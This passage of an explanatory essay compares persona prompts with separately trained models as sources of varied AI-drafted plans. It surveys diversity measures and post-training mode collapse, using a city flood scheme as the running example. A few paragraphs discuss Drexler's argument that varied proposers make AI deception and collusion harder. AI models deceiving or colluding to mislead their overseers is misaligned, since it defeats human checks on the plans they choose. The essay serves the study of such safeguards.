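# Prompted personas and separately trained models as sources of varied proposals

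## Proposers, prompts and training: the background

An AI system that helps people plan can give them one recommendation or several options to choose from. A *proposer* is a language model, or a language model with a particular prompt, that drafts one or more candidate plans. Giving one model different instructions, such as to answer as a civil engineer or as a tenants' organiser, is a cheaper way to get many proposers than using models that different developers trained separately. People choosing among the drafts usually see only the text, so they can't easily tell whether five drafts came from five models or from one, or what difference it made.

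Suppose a city wants to reduce flooding in a low-lying district beside a river, and its planning office has money for one main scheme. The office asks an AI system for five plans, has other models look for faults in them, and sends the plans and the faults they find to the council, which picks one plan. Contractors build it in stages and inspectors report back. Cities already make choices like this without AI, and most people know roughly what the options are.

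### The open agency model

The best-known statement of this division of labour comes from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023), a short post written while he was at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Drexler objected to the habit in AI safety of imagining one powerful agent that holds its own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans. He suggested imagining an agency, in the sense of an organisation, where generative models produce varied proposals, critics help people choose among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen actions within budgets and schedules. Goals enter as prompts. Plans must be readable text because other parts of the system have to act on them, and monitoring leads to revision. He thought the model suited long jobs that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug, but saw no need for it in driving a car. The flood scheme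 is clearly a long job that needs many skills.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which davidad published in December 2022, used the name slightly earlier for a much more mathematical design that separates learning a model of the world, planning against that model, and acting. He now calls that draft largely outdated. Drexler's version doesn't require a formal model of the world, so people can try it with the language models they already have.

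*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes EvoTrias, a system for improving software that separates governing, proposing and judging. A coding agent fills a fixed number of proposal slots, each of which yields at most one valid candidate. An isolated evaluator then scores the candidates, and the highest-scoring one wins. Because the number of slots is fixed, a near-duplicate draft takes up a slot that a different proposal could have used.

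A city has no evaluator like that to score a floodwall against buying out the homes on the lowest street. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), which uses a similar split into parts, says that the open agency model leaves the best action somewhat undefined. The council has to decide what "best" means as it chooses, and it can only settle trade-offs that appear in the plans it sees.

Drexler gave two reasons for having several proposers in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before the 2023 post, and reprinted the argument with small changes in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). The first is that several different systems, in implicit competition, improve the quality and reliability of answers. The second is that they make collusion harder. Some of the systems might deceive people if they could get away with it, but a joint deception is harder to keep up among many actors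 with different histories, opposing objectives and few channels between them than among a few similar actors that talk freely.

In the LessWrong discussion of *The Open Agency Model*, one commenter argued that choosing among proposals conveys little about what the reader wants. Nobody could realistically read more than about four billion proposals, the commenter reasoned, and picking one of them conveys only 32 bits, or four bytes, while a serious plan runs to kilobytes. The commenter would rather show people two drafts at a time, learn which is better, and revise. Showing four billion drafts in pairs would yield two billion bits.

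The calculation looks worse for a city council, since picking one plan of five conveys only a little over two bits. That seems right as a measure of how much a choice reveals about preferences, but a single choice can also help a city avoid a disaster, provided at least one plan lacks the fatal flaw. If the proposers supply nearly all the content of the winning plan, their omissions and errors matter more than they would if the council could reshape the plan freely.

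Drexler wrote that his architecture describes "roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", and that one large model could in principle fill all of them. In the same post he attributes varied outputs to prompts and random-number seeds. A few weeks later, in *Role Architectures* (2023), he added that similar roles may need only different prompts, while more distant roles may need extra training, whose cost can be shared across many uses. His argument about collusion requires more than different prompts, because it relies on actors with different histories. One model given five prompts can play opposing roles, but it still has a single history. A later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, lists "diverse training" beside adversarial roles and constrained communication.

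### How a model comes to draft a plan

A language model is a large set of numbers, its *weights*, which turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *pretraining*, a developer starts from random weights and adjusts them over an enormous body of text to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever document it is given, whether a planning report or an angry letter. In *Role Architectures*, Drexler stresses that to predict the text well, the model has to capture the thinking of people from different professions, cultures, moods and levels of education.

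*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. The developer sets up a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes what that character would reply. Further training then promotes replies in which the Assistant is knowledgeable and helpful and suppresses replies in which it is ineffective or harmful, as the AI developer Anthropic explains in its post on the *persona selection model*. The result is an *aligned model*, which here means only that the model follows instructions and matches human preferences fairly well. The term doesn't imply that anyone should trust the model with power.

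Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out one of them and refines it. They support this with evidence from models' behaviour and internals. If they are right, the aligned model's usual voice is one of these characters, and a *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a given person, role or point of view, is a request for another.

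It is less clear how far a prompt can move the model from its usual voice. In Anthropic's work on the *assistant axis*, researchers mapped many personas inside three models and found that the largest difference between personas was how much each resembled the trained Assistant. Evaluator, consultant and analyst were among the closest to the Assistant, and ghost, hermit and bohemian were among the furthest from it. A planning office would ask for the consultant and the analyst, so a panel of professional personas may vary less than its job titles suggest. However, personas that are close together inside a network need not write similar flood plans.

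Prompts can vary in more than the role they assign. Drexler mentions goals, budget limits and rough sketches of the desired plan, so the office could also ask one model for a plan that builds nothing, or a plan at half the price.

The last ingredient is chance. At each step the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is *sampling*, and it is why the same prompt gives different drafts on different runs. One early token can settle the whole plan. Suppose a draft has reached the words "the main defence should be a", and the model gives "floodwall" 70%, "wetland" 20% and "reservoir" 10% (treating each as a single token). *Temperature* is the setting that flattens or sharpens these odds:

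| Temperature | floodwall | wetland | reservoir |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |

A higher temperature makes the model more likely to propose the wetland, but it never changes how the options rank by probability. An option with almost no probability stays rare unless the temperature is so high that the text starts to become incoherent.

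### Five sources of several drafts

The planning office can get its five plans in at least five ways, which can be ordered by how much training the proposers share.

| Source of the drafts | What differs between drafts | What they still share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One aligned model, sampled repeatedly | The random draws | Weights and prompt |
| One aligned model with persona prompts | The random draws and the role | Weights, so all of the training |
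| A base model beside its aligned version | Whether the model went through post-training | Pretraining |
| Fine-tuned variants of one base model | The further training that each variant received | Pretraining |
| Separately trained models | Starting weights, the pretraining run, post-training, usually the developer | Often much of the same public text, and similar methods |

A *fine-tuned variant* is one of several models made by training the same base model further in different ways, for instance one on engineering reports and another on the minutes of residents' meetings. A *separately trained model* has its own starting weights and its own pretraining.

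Moving up the ladder does not necessarily make plans differ more or their mistakes overlap less. A persona prompt might change the text of a plan more than a change of developer does, because it explicitly asks for a change. A change of developer might leave the plans looking much the same but still change where the errors occur.

### Variety and independence of failures

"Diverse proposals" can mean either of those quantities, and Drexler's phrase about quality and reliability does not distinguish them. *Variety* is how far the proposals in a set differ in meaning. Without it, the city may never see a good option. If all five drafts propose floodwalls, the council does not get to consider moving the forty lowest households instead. *Independence of failures* is the degree to which one proposer's mistake does not make another's more likely, which helps protect the city from a set in which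 every option has the same hidden flaw.

Suppose the office gives one aligned model five personas. The engineer proposes a floodwall, the ecologist a restored wetland upstream, the housing officer a buyout of the lowest street, the emergency planner removable barriers with a warning system, and the drainage manager bigger pumps. The five plans differ in cost, in who has to move and in what the riverbank will look like.

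Every plan also has to assume a design storm, the heaviest rainfall it must withstand, and the model always takes that figure from the same old rainfall table, which understates the storms the district now gets. So the wall is too low, the wetland is too small, the housing officer's buy-out stops one street short, the barriers aren't high enough and the pumps can't keep up. The plans gave the council a real choice about money, land and disruption, but the same storm would flood the district under all five.

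The reverse can also happen. Two separately trained models might both propose a floodwall, which is very little variety. One uses the old rainfall table, and the other uses recent figures but underprices the foundations. Neither plan is good, but anyone who compares them will notice that they assume different storms and prices, and will ask why.

Independence usually helps by producing a disagreement that someone can see, so the two aims can diverge. Another commenter under Drexler's post imagined clusters of agents in which the system silently queries 10 to 20 others to make sure that none proposes a significantly different plan. That scheme treats variety as a warning. Agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the agents are independent, and twenty copies of one model reading from the same table would agree perfectly. Five proposers that each get the storm wrong one time in five would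 all get it wrong together about once in 3,000 tries if their errors were independent, and once in five if their errors always coincided.

*pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) describes a system for developing economic theory in which four agents work on the same puzzle. One proposes the economic force at work, another how to formalize it, and a third where it sits in the literature, while a skeptic criticizes all three proposals. The agents cannot communicate directly, and the skeptic's objections reach the human researcher unresolved. This is a sound way to stop early agreement from suppressing dissent. But the paper's description of the proposals as "independent" can mislead, because the agents may all run on the same underlying model. A false belief in its weights can then affect all of them, including the skeptic, even if they exchange no messages.

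The same goes for Drexler's conditions against collusion. Cutting the channels between actors makes it harder for them to conspire, but they can still make the same honest mistake without communicating. Similarity between actors matters for both collusion and shared mistakes. Drexler names two relevant kinds of difference, opposing objectives and different histories, and a persona prompt can supply only the first.

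His critics can rescue a set of plans whose proposers all failed together, but only if the critics don't have the same *shared blind spot*, meaning a kind of case on which several of them tend to fail at once. An auditor persona on the model that wrote the flood plans may well check the height of the wall against the same old table and find it correct. A different model might avoid this mistake, and so would a hydrologist with readings from the city's own rain gauges.

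## How the variety of a set of proposals is measured

It is hard to tell whether five drafts from one model prompted with different personas vary more than five drafts from five developers' models, so researchers use numerical measures of variety. There are several, and they can rank the same two sets in opposite orders.

### Embedding similarity

The cheapest method starts with an *embedding model*, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for instance, produces 1,536 numbers per text. The *embedding similarity* of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they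 are at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

To measure the variety of a whole set, researchers average the similarity over every pair of proposals. A set of four proposals has six pairs. A low average means a varied set.

The average similarity does not show how the plans are grouped. Suppose two of four flood plans propose floodwalls and two propose buyouts, with a similarity of 0.8 between plans of the same kind and 0 between plans of different kinds. The average over the six pairs is 0.27. Four plans of four different kinds, each with a similarity of 0.27 to the others, have the same average, but the council has four kinds of plan to choose from instead of two.

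### The Vendi score

The *Vendi score*, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2022, gives those two sets different scores. It measures the effective number of distinct items in a set. A set of n items scores 1 if they are all identical and n if no two have anything in common.

The calculation starts with a square table of the similarities between plans, with one row and one column per plan. The diagonal entries are all 1 because they compare each plan with itself. Every entry is then divided by the number of plans. The eigenvalues of the resulting table measure how much of the set lies along each of several independent directions. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated as shares of a whole. Their entropy, −Σ λ ln λ, is large when the shares are even and zero when one share is the whole. The score is e raised to the power of this entropy.

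When every pair among n plans has the same similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + (n − 1)s)/n and the other n − 1 are each (1 − s)/n. Four plans that all have a similarity of 0.8 therefore give shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The large share contributes 0.138 to the entropy and each small one contributes 0.150, for a total of about 0.588. The score is e to the power 0.588, or 1.80, so the four plans count as slightly fewer than two distinct plans. For the two floodwalls and two buyouts, the shares are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 1.018, and the score is 2.77. This score is above 2 because the two plans of each kind are similar but not identical.

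| Four plans | Mean pairwise similarity | Vendi score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All identical | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every pair at 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Two pairs, 0.8 inside each and 0 across | 0.27 | 2.77 |
| Every pair at 0.27 | 0.27 | 3.64 |
| Nothing in common | 0.00 | 4.00 |

The score also depends on how evenly the plans are spread over the kinds. One floodwall and one unrelated buyout score 2. Adding an exact copy of the floodwall lowers the score to 1.89, even though the council still has both options. This evenness may not matter to a council, because a person who will pick a single plan cares more about how many distinct options there are than about how often each one appears.

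Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, define an "effective channel count", K*, for groups of AI agents that work on the same problem. K* is the Vendi score computed with cosine similarity. They scale each agent's embedding to length 1, divide the table of cosine similarities by its trace (the sum of its diagonal), take the entropy of the eigenvalues using logarithms to base 2, and raise 2 to that power. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the trace equals the number of outputs, n, and dividing by it matches the Vendi score's division by n. Raising 2 to an entropy in base 2 gives the same result as raising e to that entropy in natural logarithms.

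Because the calculation needs only a table of similarities, it works for things other than text. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on getting more varied outputs from a model, applies it to generated images and the folded shapes of designed proteins, with a suitable similarity for each. The choice of similarity strongly affects the score, however, and Yang and colleagues warn that K* depends on the embedding model. They used NV-Embed-v2, but other researchers use different models, so a score of 1.5 in one study needn't mean the same as 1.5 in another. Scores can also be low overall, as on one reasoning benchmark where K* for Yang and colleagues' groups of agents stayed between about 1.2 and 1.5. Comparing sets is safer than relying on a single score, provided the sets have the same size and embedding model.

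### When wording passes for meaning

Embeddings pick up phrasing as well as meaning. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, collected ideas for fitness products from people and from language models, and found pairs that embedding similarity ranked in the wrong order. One person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables daily, and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day and listed examples. These ideas are nearly the same, but their similarity was only 0.37. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, although they are different products. The model had described both in terms of sensors, tracking and a companion app.

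The error carries over to the Vendi score. The pair of fruit ideas scores 1.86 and the kettlebell and jump rope pair scores 1.51, so the fruit pair is measured as more varied even though it contains only one idea.

Deng and colleagues argue that embedding measures exaggerate how much more varied people are than models, because people word the same idea in many ways and a model words different ideas similarly. When they compared people with an unprompted model, the standardised gap was two to three times as large with embeddings as with their own measure, which is based on meaning. But both kinds of measure ranked their experimental conditions in the same order. This suggests that embeddings can be used to tell which of two sources gives more variety, but not reliably how much more.

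It is less clear whether that holds when all the proposers are models. A persona prompt changes vocabulary almost by design, since a tenants' organiser and a civil engineer use different words for the same wall. Separately trained models may also have their own house styles. Either effect could raise a score without adding an option, and the two effects may not be the same size. A comparison of personas with separate models that uses only embeddings could therefore wrongly favour either one.

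Geng and colleagues reduce the effect of phrasing by comparing short descriptions of stories' attributes instead of full stories. They have each story annotated on eight attributes, including premise, setting, tone and resolution, then compute a Vendi score on the embeddings for each attribute and average the eight scores. The planning office could do the same with a plan's location, its main structure and the people it displaces.

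### Asking a judge

Another approach is to have a human or machine judge, rather than vectors, decide whether two responses differ in a way that matters, and then count the distinct ones. The judge needs a definition of what matters, and Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that this definition has to change with the task.

One taxonomy sorts tasks into eight types, each with its own definition of a relevant difference. The answer to which Spanish-speaking country is the largest should not vary. A model should always give the same number of divisors for 196, but it can use different methods to find it. Two riddles should differ in their creative elements. People can only partly check whether a design for a comfortable, low-energy room is good, and for such tasks the relevant difference is in the solution strategy. For advice,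 it is in the point of view. A request for a flood plan is most like the room design task, but also partly like a request for advice.

Jain and colleagues had 22 people label 105 pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as "same" or "different". Half the people were told only to look for meaningful differences, and half were given a definition of difference for the specific task. The two groups' majority votes agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers then compared automatic measures with the judgments of the group that had only the general instruction. The correlation was 0.63 for word overlap, 0.78 for embedding similarity, and between 0.90 and 0.94 for three language models acting as judges, each given the definition for the task.

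On design problems like the room, word overlap and embeddings fell further behind the judges, scoring 0.46 and 0.66 against their 0.83 to 1.00. These figures rest on only 15 pairs per task type, and the paper's introduction gives slightly different overall numbers (0.81 for embeddings, for example), so the exact values are not very reliable. The ranking of the measures is more believable, and it fits the kettlebell example.

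In their main experiments, Jain and colleagues had models write five responses per prompt and reported how many were functionally different, from 1 to 5. This count is easier for a planning office to understand than an entropy. But turning judgments about pairs into a count requires a rule, because sameness doesn't always carry over from one pair to the next. A judge might say that a floodwall is the same scheme as a floodwall with a small wetland, and that the second plan is the same as a large wetland with a low wall, but that the first and third are different. Depending on the rule, the three plans count as one option or two.

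Whether more variety is desirable also depends on the type of task. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or used prompts that asked for diverse answers in general, models gave about two different answers on average to questions with one correct answer. That would count as an improvement on a general-purpose score.

A flood plan answers both open and factual questions. The council gains from seeing different answers to the open question of what to build. But if five drafts give five figures for how much rain the district should expect in a severe storm, at least four of them are wrong. Any score that covers the whole text combines these two kinds of difference. The office would learn more by scoring the schemes for variety and separately checking the assumptions for disagreement.

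### Coding ideas by category

Deng and colleagues sorted ideas into categories rather than making yes-or-no judgements. Anthropic's Claude labelled each idea in detail and then merged the labels into broader groups. The researchers revised these by hand into 28 categories along three dimensions: nine areas of fitness, nine psychological needs and ten product forms. GPT-4o then assigned each idea one category from each dimension. For example, it labelled a portable dumbbell set for use on holiday as strength, convenience and traditional equipment.

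The labels give three measures of a set's variety: how many of the 28 categories it covers, how many distinct three-way combinations it contains out of a possible 810, and the average number of dimensions, from 0 to 3, on which two of its ideas differ. For example, an endurance coaching subscription and a piece of smart strength equipment that both serve a wish for progress cover five categories and two combinations, and they differ on two dimensions.

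The planning office could code its plans by where the work happens, how the scheme reduces harm, and who has to act when the river rises. A floodwall and removable barriers both hold water back at the riverbank, but somebody has to put the barriers up, so the two plans differ on one of the three dimensions. The floodwall and the buyout differ on at least two. Rewording a plan wouldn't change its codes, as long as the labeller reads it correctly.

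A coding scheme requires someone to decide in advance which differences count. Two floodwalls that displace different streets get identical codes unless the scheme has a dimension for displacement. Finer categories also produce higher scores, so numbers from different schemes aren't comparable. A language model does the labelling, so its tendencies could affect the results. Deng and colleagues checked for this by repeating the labelling with a Google model, and their findings held.

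Counts of this kind grow with the number of ideas, so comparisons also need sets of equal size. Deng and colleagues drew groups of ten participants with ten ideas each, repeated this a hundred times, and averaged the results.

### Variety between sessions and within a session

A set of proposals can be repetitive because the proposers all start with similar ideas, or because each starts with a different idea and then stays close to it. Deng and colleagues measure these two causes separately. They define a *session* as one person, or one fresh conversation with a model, producing ten ideas in sequence with the earlier ones in view.

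*Between-session variety* is how much independent sessions differ from each other. It is measured only on the first idea of each session, because earlier ideas can influence later ones. *Within-session variety* is how widely a single session ranges. The number of categories the session has covered is counted after each of its ten ideas, and a straight line is fitted to the counts. The slope of the line is the number of new categories per idea. It can't exceed 3, since an idea has one label on each of three dimensions, and a flat slope means that the session keeps to the categories of its early ideas.

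Measuring the first ideas separately from the ones that follow can change the diagnosis. People and GPT-4o without a persona both gained about one new category per idea, so within a session the model got stuck no more than a person did. They differed in their first ideas, which were much more alike across separate sessions with the model than across people. A single score for all the ideas would have shown that people were more varied, but not where to intervene.

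The kind of variety that matters depends on how the planning office collects its drafts. Only between-session variety matters if the office opens five fresh conversations and takes one plan from each, while within-session variety matters if it asks for a list of five in one conversation. An office that collects ten drafts from each of five personas needs both. A persona that produces an unusual first plan followed by nine near-copies would score very well on between-session variety and poorly on within-session variety.

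### Counting only proposals that are good enough

Every measure described so far can rise because the proposals got worse. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, point out that random tokens are as diverse as text can be, but useless. They therefore count variety only among outputs that meet a quality standard, an approach called *quality gating*.

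They worked mostly with computer programs, where validity and distinctness can both be checked exactly. Each of 108 prompts described some input data and asked for any function that processes it, and each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the tests, even if their code differed. One of their scores is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number of programs written. If 8 of the 32 programs crash and the other 24 are valid but only ten of them are distinct, the score is 10/32, or 0.31.

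That fraction is misleading when sets differ in size. A model that proposes a floodwall half the time and a buyout half the time produces 1.5 distinct schemes on average in two drafts, a score of 0.75, but almost exactly 2 in ten drafts, a score of 0.20. Shypula and colleagues therefore also average over pairs of drafts, which gives 0.5 for this model at any number of drafts. In their version for programs, however, a working program and a broken one count as different, so a few failures can raise the score. Their version for stories avoids this by multiplying the two stories' quality scores (each between 0 and 1) by one minus the stories' similarity, so any pair that includes a bad story adds little.

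Base models produced more varied code than their post-trained versions when variety was measured from embeddings of the code alone, but the order reversed when the measure also took validity into account. Among valid programs only, models trained on human preferences repeated themselves more than models that had only learned from example answers, but they still scored higher overall because many more of their programs ran. The overall score measures how much usable variety a fixed number of drafts yields, while the comparison among valid programs measures how varied the usable drafts are. The overall score is more relevant to an office with five slots for plans, since every unusable draft wastes a slot.

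Geng and colleagues count a response only if its quality exceeds 95% of the average that the same model achieves on the same prompt when it simply answers. They then compute the Vendi score on the responses that pass. With the temperature raised to 5 and the choice limited to the 20 most likely tokens, one model's average score on fiction dropped from 5.25 to 0.03. Any non-empty set scores at least 1, so an average of 0.03 means that hardly any prompt yielded even one story that passed.

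Gating can also make variety appear to grow when it hasn't. Across Qwen 3.5 models of increasing size, the gated score for plain sampling on fiction rose because the larger models wrote better stories, and more of those stories passed. The ungated score barely changed (5.85 for the smallest model and 5.79 for a much larger one). Anyone reporting a gated score should also report the ungated one.

If the quality bar is set relative to each model, it is lower for a weaker model, so plans that pass for one developer's system might fail for another's. A fair comparison of personas with separate models would hold all the proposers to one standard. The choice of quality judge also matters. Jain and colleagues found a steep trade-off between variety and quality when they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a general scoring model, but almost none for GPT-4o when they used measures tailored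 to the task. A general-purpose judge might well reject a plan to move forty households as unrealistic, and so remove the only plan that didn't propose a wall.

### Shared mistakes

None of these measures can detect whether the proposals share a mistake. The five flood plans, for example, all rely on the outdated rainfall table. Replacing the old figure with the current one would change a few digits in each text, which would barely change its embedding. The category codes would stay the same, and a judge asked to count different strategies would still find five. The gate would remove the plans only if whoever assesses quality knows that the table is out of date. The office could add the design storm as a separate category, but all five plans would get the same code whether they shared the outdated figure or the correct one.

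K* is the easiest of the measures to misread, because the term "effective channel" suggests independence. In the theory of Yang and colleagues, each channel is an independent source of information about the right answer, with some probability α of supplying any given missing piece. After K channels, the expected share of the uncertainty that remains is at most (1 − α)^K, so if α is a half, three channels leave at most an eighth. But nobody can compute K without knowing the answer, so the researchers substitute K*, which they compute from the texts alone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that K* measures differences in meaning, whether or not those differences bear on the task. The five flood plans could therefore have a high K* and still contain only a single, incorrect source of information about rainfall.

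They also computed K* separately for agents that answered correctly and agents that answered wrongly, and found that accuracy was higher where the correct reasoning was more varied. Separating the agents this way requires an answer key. K* for the agents that answered wrongly measures how differently they reasoned, not whether they tend to get the same questions wrong.

Measuring whether proposers fail independently requires different data: many questions with known answers and a record of which proposers missed each one. One then compares the number of questions they missed together with the number expected if their errors were independent. The planning office could collect some of this data before it builds anything by checking each proposer's rainfall and cost figures for past schemes against gauge readings and final bills.

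## Why one aligned model repeats itself, and what temperature changes

If a planning office asks one aligned model for a flood plan in five fresh conversations, the five plans will probably be very similar. Researchers call this *mode collapse*: a model's answers concentrate on a few typical responses when many would be acceptable. Most of it comes from training. Pretraining fits one set of probabilities to text by millions of people, and post-training then moves most of the probability to the answers that score best. Temperature is applied after training, when the model generates text, so it can only adjust the probabilities that training produced.

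### One distribution for everyone's text

People propose different ideas partly because they know different things. Deng and colleagues imagine a birdwatcher who proposes a hiking app that plans routes around migration seasons, and a sedentary software engineer who proposes a fitness app that works like a game. A language model learns from both people's writing but ends up with one pooled distribution instead of one for each person. Deng and colleagues call the missing structure *knowledge partitioning* and attribute much of the similarity between separate sessions to its absence.

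But pooling alone doesn't make drafts alike. If 40% of writers on flooding favour a wall, a model that matched their writing exactly would propose a wall in 40% of its drafts, and five drafts would differ about as much as the proposals of five writers picked at random. The city could choose to call a hydrologist and a tenants' organiser, but it can't choose which kinds of writer the pooled model draws on for each draft. Writers also count in proportion to how much they wrote, so a view that few people put in writing starts with a low probability.

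### How post-training magnifies small preferences

Many post-training methods use a *reward*, a number that estimates how much people would like an answer. The developer trains the model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Write p(x) for the starting probability of an answer x, q(x) for its new probability and r(x) for its reward. Training then tries to maximise

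Σ q(x) r(x) − β Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of separating. At the maximum, r(x) − β ln(q(x)/p(x)) has the same value for every answer, and solving for q(x) gives

q(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley put this into the title of a 2022 paper, *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference*: the old probabilities are the prior, and the reward plays the part of the evidence.

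Suppose the starting model proposes a floodwall with probability 0.4, a wetland with 0.3, a buyout with 0.2 and removable barriers with 0.1. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and β is 0.2. The multipliers, e^(reward/β), are e⁵, e⁴, e³ and e², or about 148, 55, 20 and 7.4. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 59.4, 16.4, 4.0 and 0.7, which add up to 80.5, so the floodwall's probability rises from 40% to 59.4/80.5, or about 74%.

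| | Floodwall | Wetland | Buyout | Barriers | Effective number of plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before post-training | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 |
| β = 1 | 48% | 29% | 16% | 7% | 3.3 |
| β = 0.2 | 74% | 20% | 5% | 0.9% | 2.1 |
| β = 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.8% | 0.06% | 1.4 |

The last column is the Vendi score of a very large set of drafts if the four schemes have nothing in common.

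The wetland's reward was only 0.2 below the floodwall's, but with β at 0.2, each 0.2 gap in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-reward scheme over the lower one by e, about 2.7. Post-training raises the odds of a floodwall over barriers from 4 to 1 to about 80 to 1. The average number of different schemes in five drafts falls from 2.8 to 1.9, and the chance that all five propose a floodwall rises from one in a hundred to more than one in five.

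The reward is usually an average over many raters, so it can hide disagreement among them. A buyout that a third of raters love and the rest dislike gets a middling score, and the exponent then makes the model rarely propose it to anyone.

Two answers with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies, so a reward that only separates right answers from wrong ones should narrow the right answers less than a reward that ranks them by taste. But the formula describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach, and in part of post-training the model learns to copy example answers, without any reward. Researchers therefore have to measure variety after each stage to find out where it is lost.

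### Where in post-training the variety disappears

RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's choices between answers. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of how this affects variety. According to the summary in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), it found that RLHF reduced variety among answers to the same prompt and also among answers to different prompts. Because of the second effect, a model could propose the same scheme for a coastal town and a riverside town.

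Karouzos and colleagues then tested which stage of post-training is responsible, using Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released the versions saved after each stage. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested questions. Each version gave 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers measured variety mainly as one minus the average embedding similarity.

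Post-training followed three routes from one base model. The Think route produces a model that reasons at length before answering. In the first stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to copy 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models. It then went through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair and lowers that of the worse one, and finally through reinforcement learning on answers that can be scored. The Instruct route used the same three stages with different data, and the RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

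| Route | Copying example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of the base model's variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks. The Think model lost most of its variety by copying, before any preference training, so the exponential rule can't be the whole explanation. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss to narrow data. Two teachers with related training write similar answers, and the student learns to reproduce them. The Instruct model started from the Think model after copying and trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. It regained a median of 40% of the lost variety, but DPO then removed much of what it had regained. DPO had little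 effect on the Think model, probably because the better and worse answers in each pair were already close to the model's typical answer.

On average, the effective number of distinct answers among 16 fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. For stories it fell from 6.9 to 2.6, and for PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, from 4.6 to 1.6. The wording became more varied over the same training. On the Think route, a score for distinct word sequences in the stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A council could therefore receive five drafts that describe the same scheme in different words.

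It is harder to say how much of this is a real loss. An aligned model's house style can bring embeddings closer together, and a measure of whether answers contradict one another fell much less. On the contested questions, it was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct, where 1 means the answers neither imply nor contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the remaining contradictions are different points of view or incoherence.

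Some of the lost variety was also worthless. When the researchers kept only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions. An AI judge preferred the aligned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept all their variety in stories but won only about half of those comparisons, so their stories were no better than the base model's.

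RL-Zero's 93% fits the idea that a pass/fail reward leaves the passing answers in their old proportions, but the Instruct model fits it less well. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety, and Karouzos and colleagues think the training concentrated the model on the most common correct method. A method that already comes up often is also rewarded often, an effect the ideal formula leaves out.

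They also switched off the Think models' reasoning to test whether it was reducing variety. They concluded that this restored none, but their own figures show that it did for summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, variety doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose on both sets of news summaries. However, the summaries got much worse, winning 12.5% of comparisons with a reference summary instead of 38%. Variety barely changed on most other tasks, so the wider conclusion that the collapse is in the weights still looks right.

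In the same experiment, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, because its wrong answers differed from one another. The Think model gained only 0.4 points, since it was already right 93% of the time and its 16 answers were nearly identical. Voting made every model worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

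### Varied answers without different points of view

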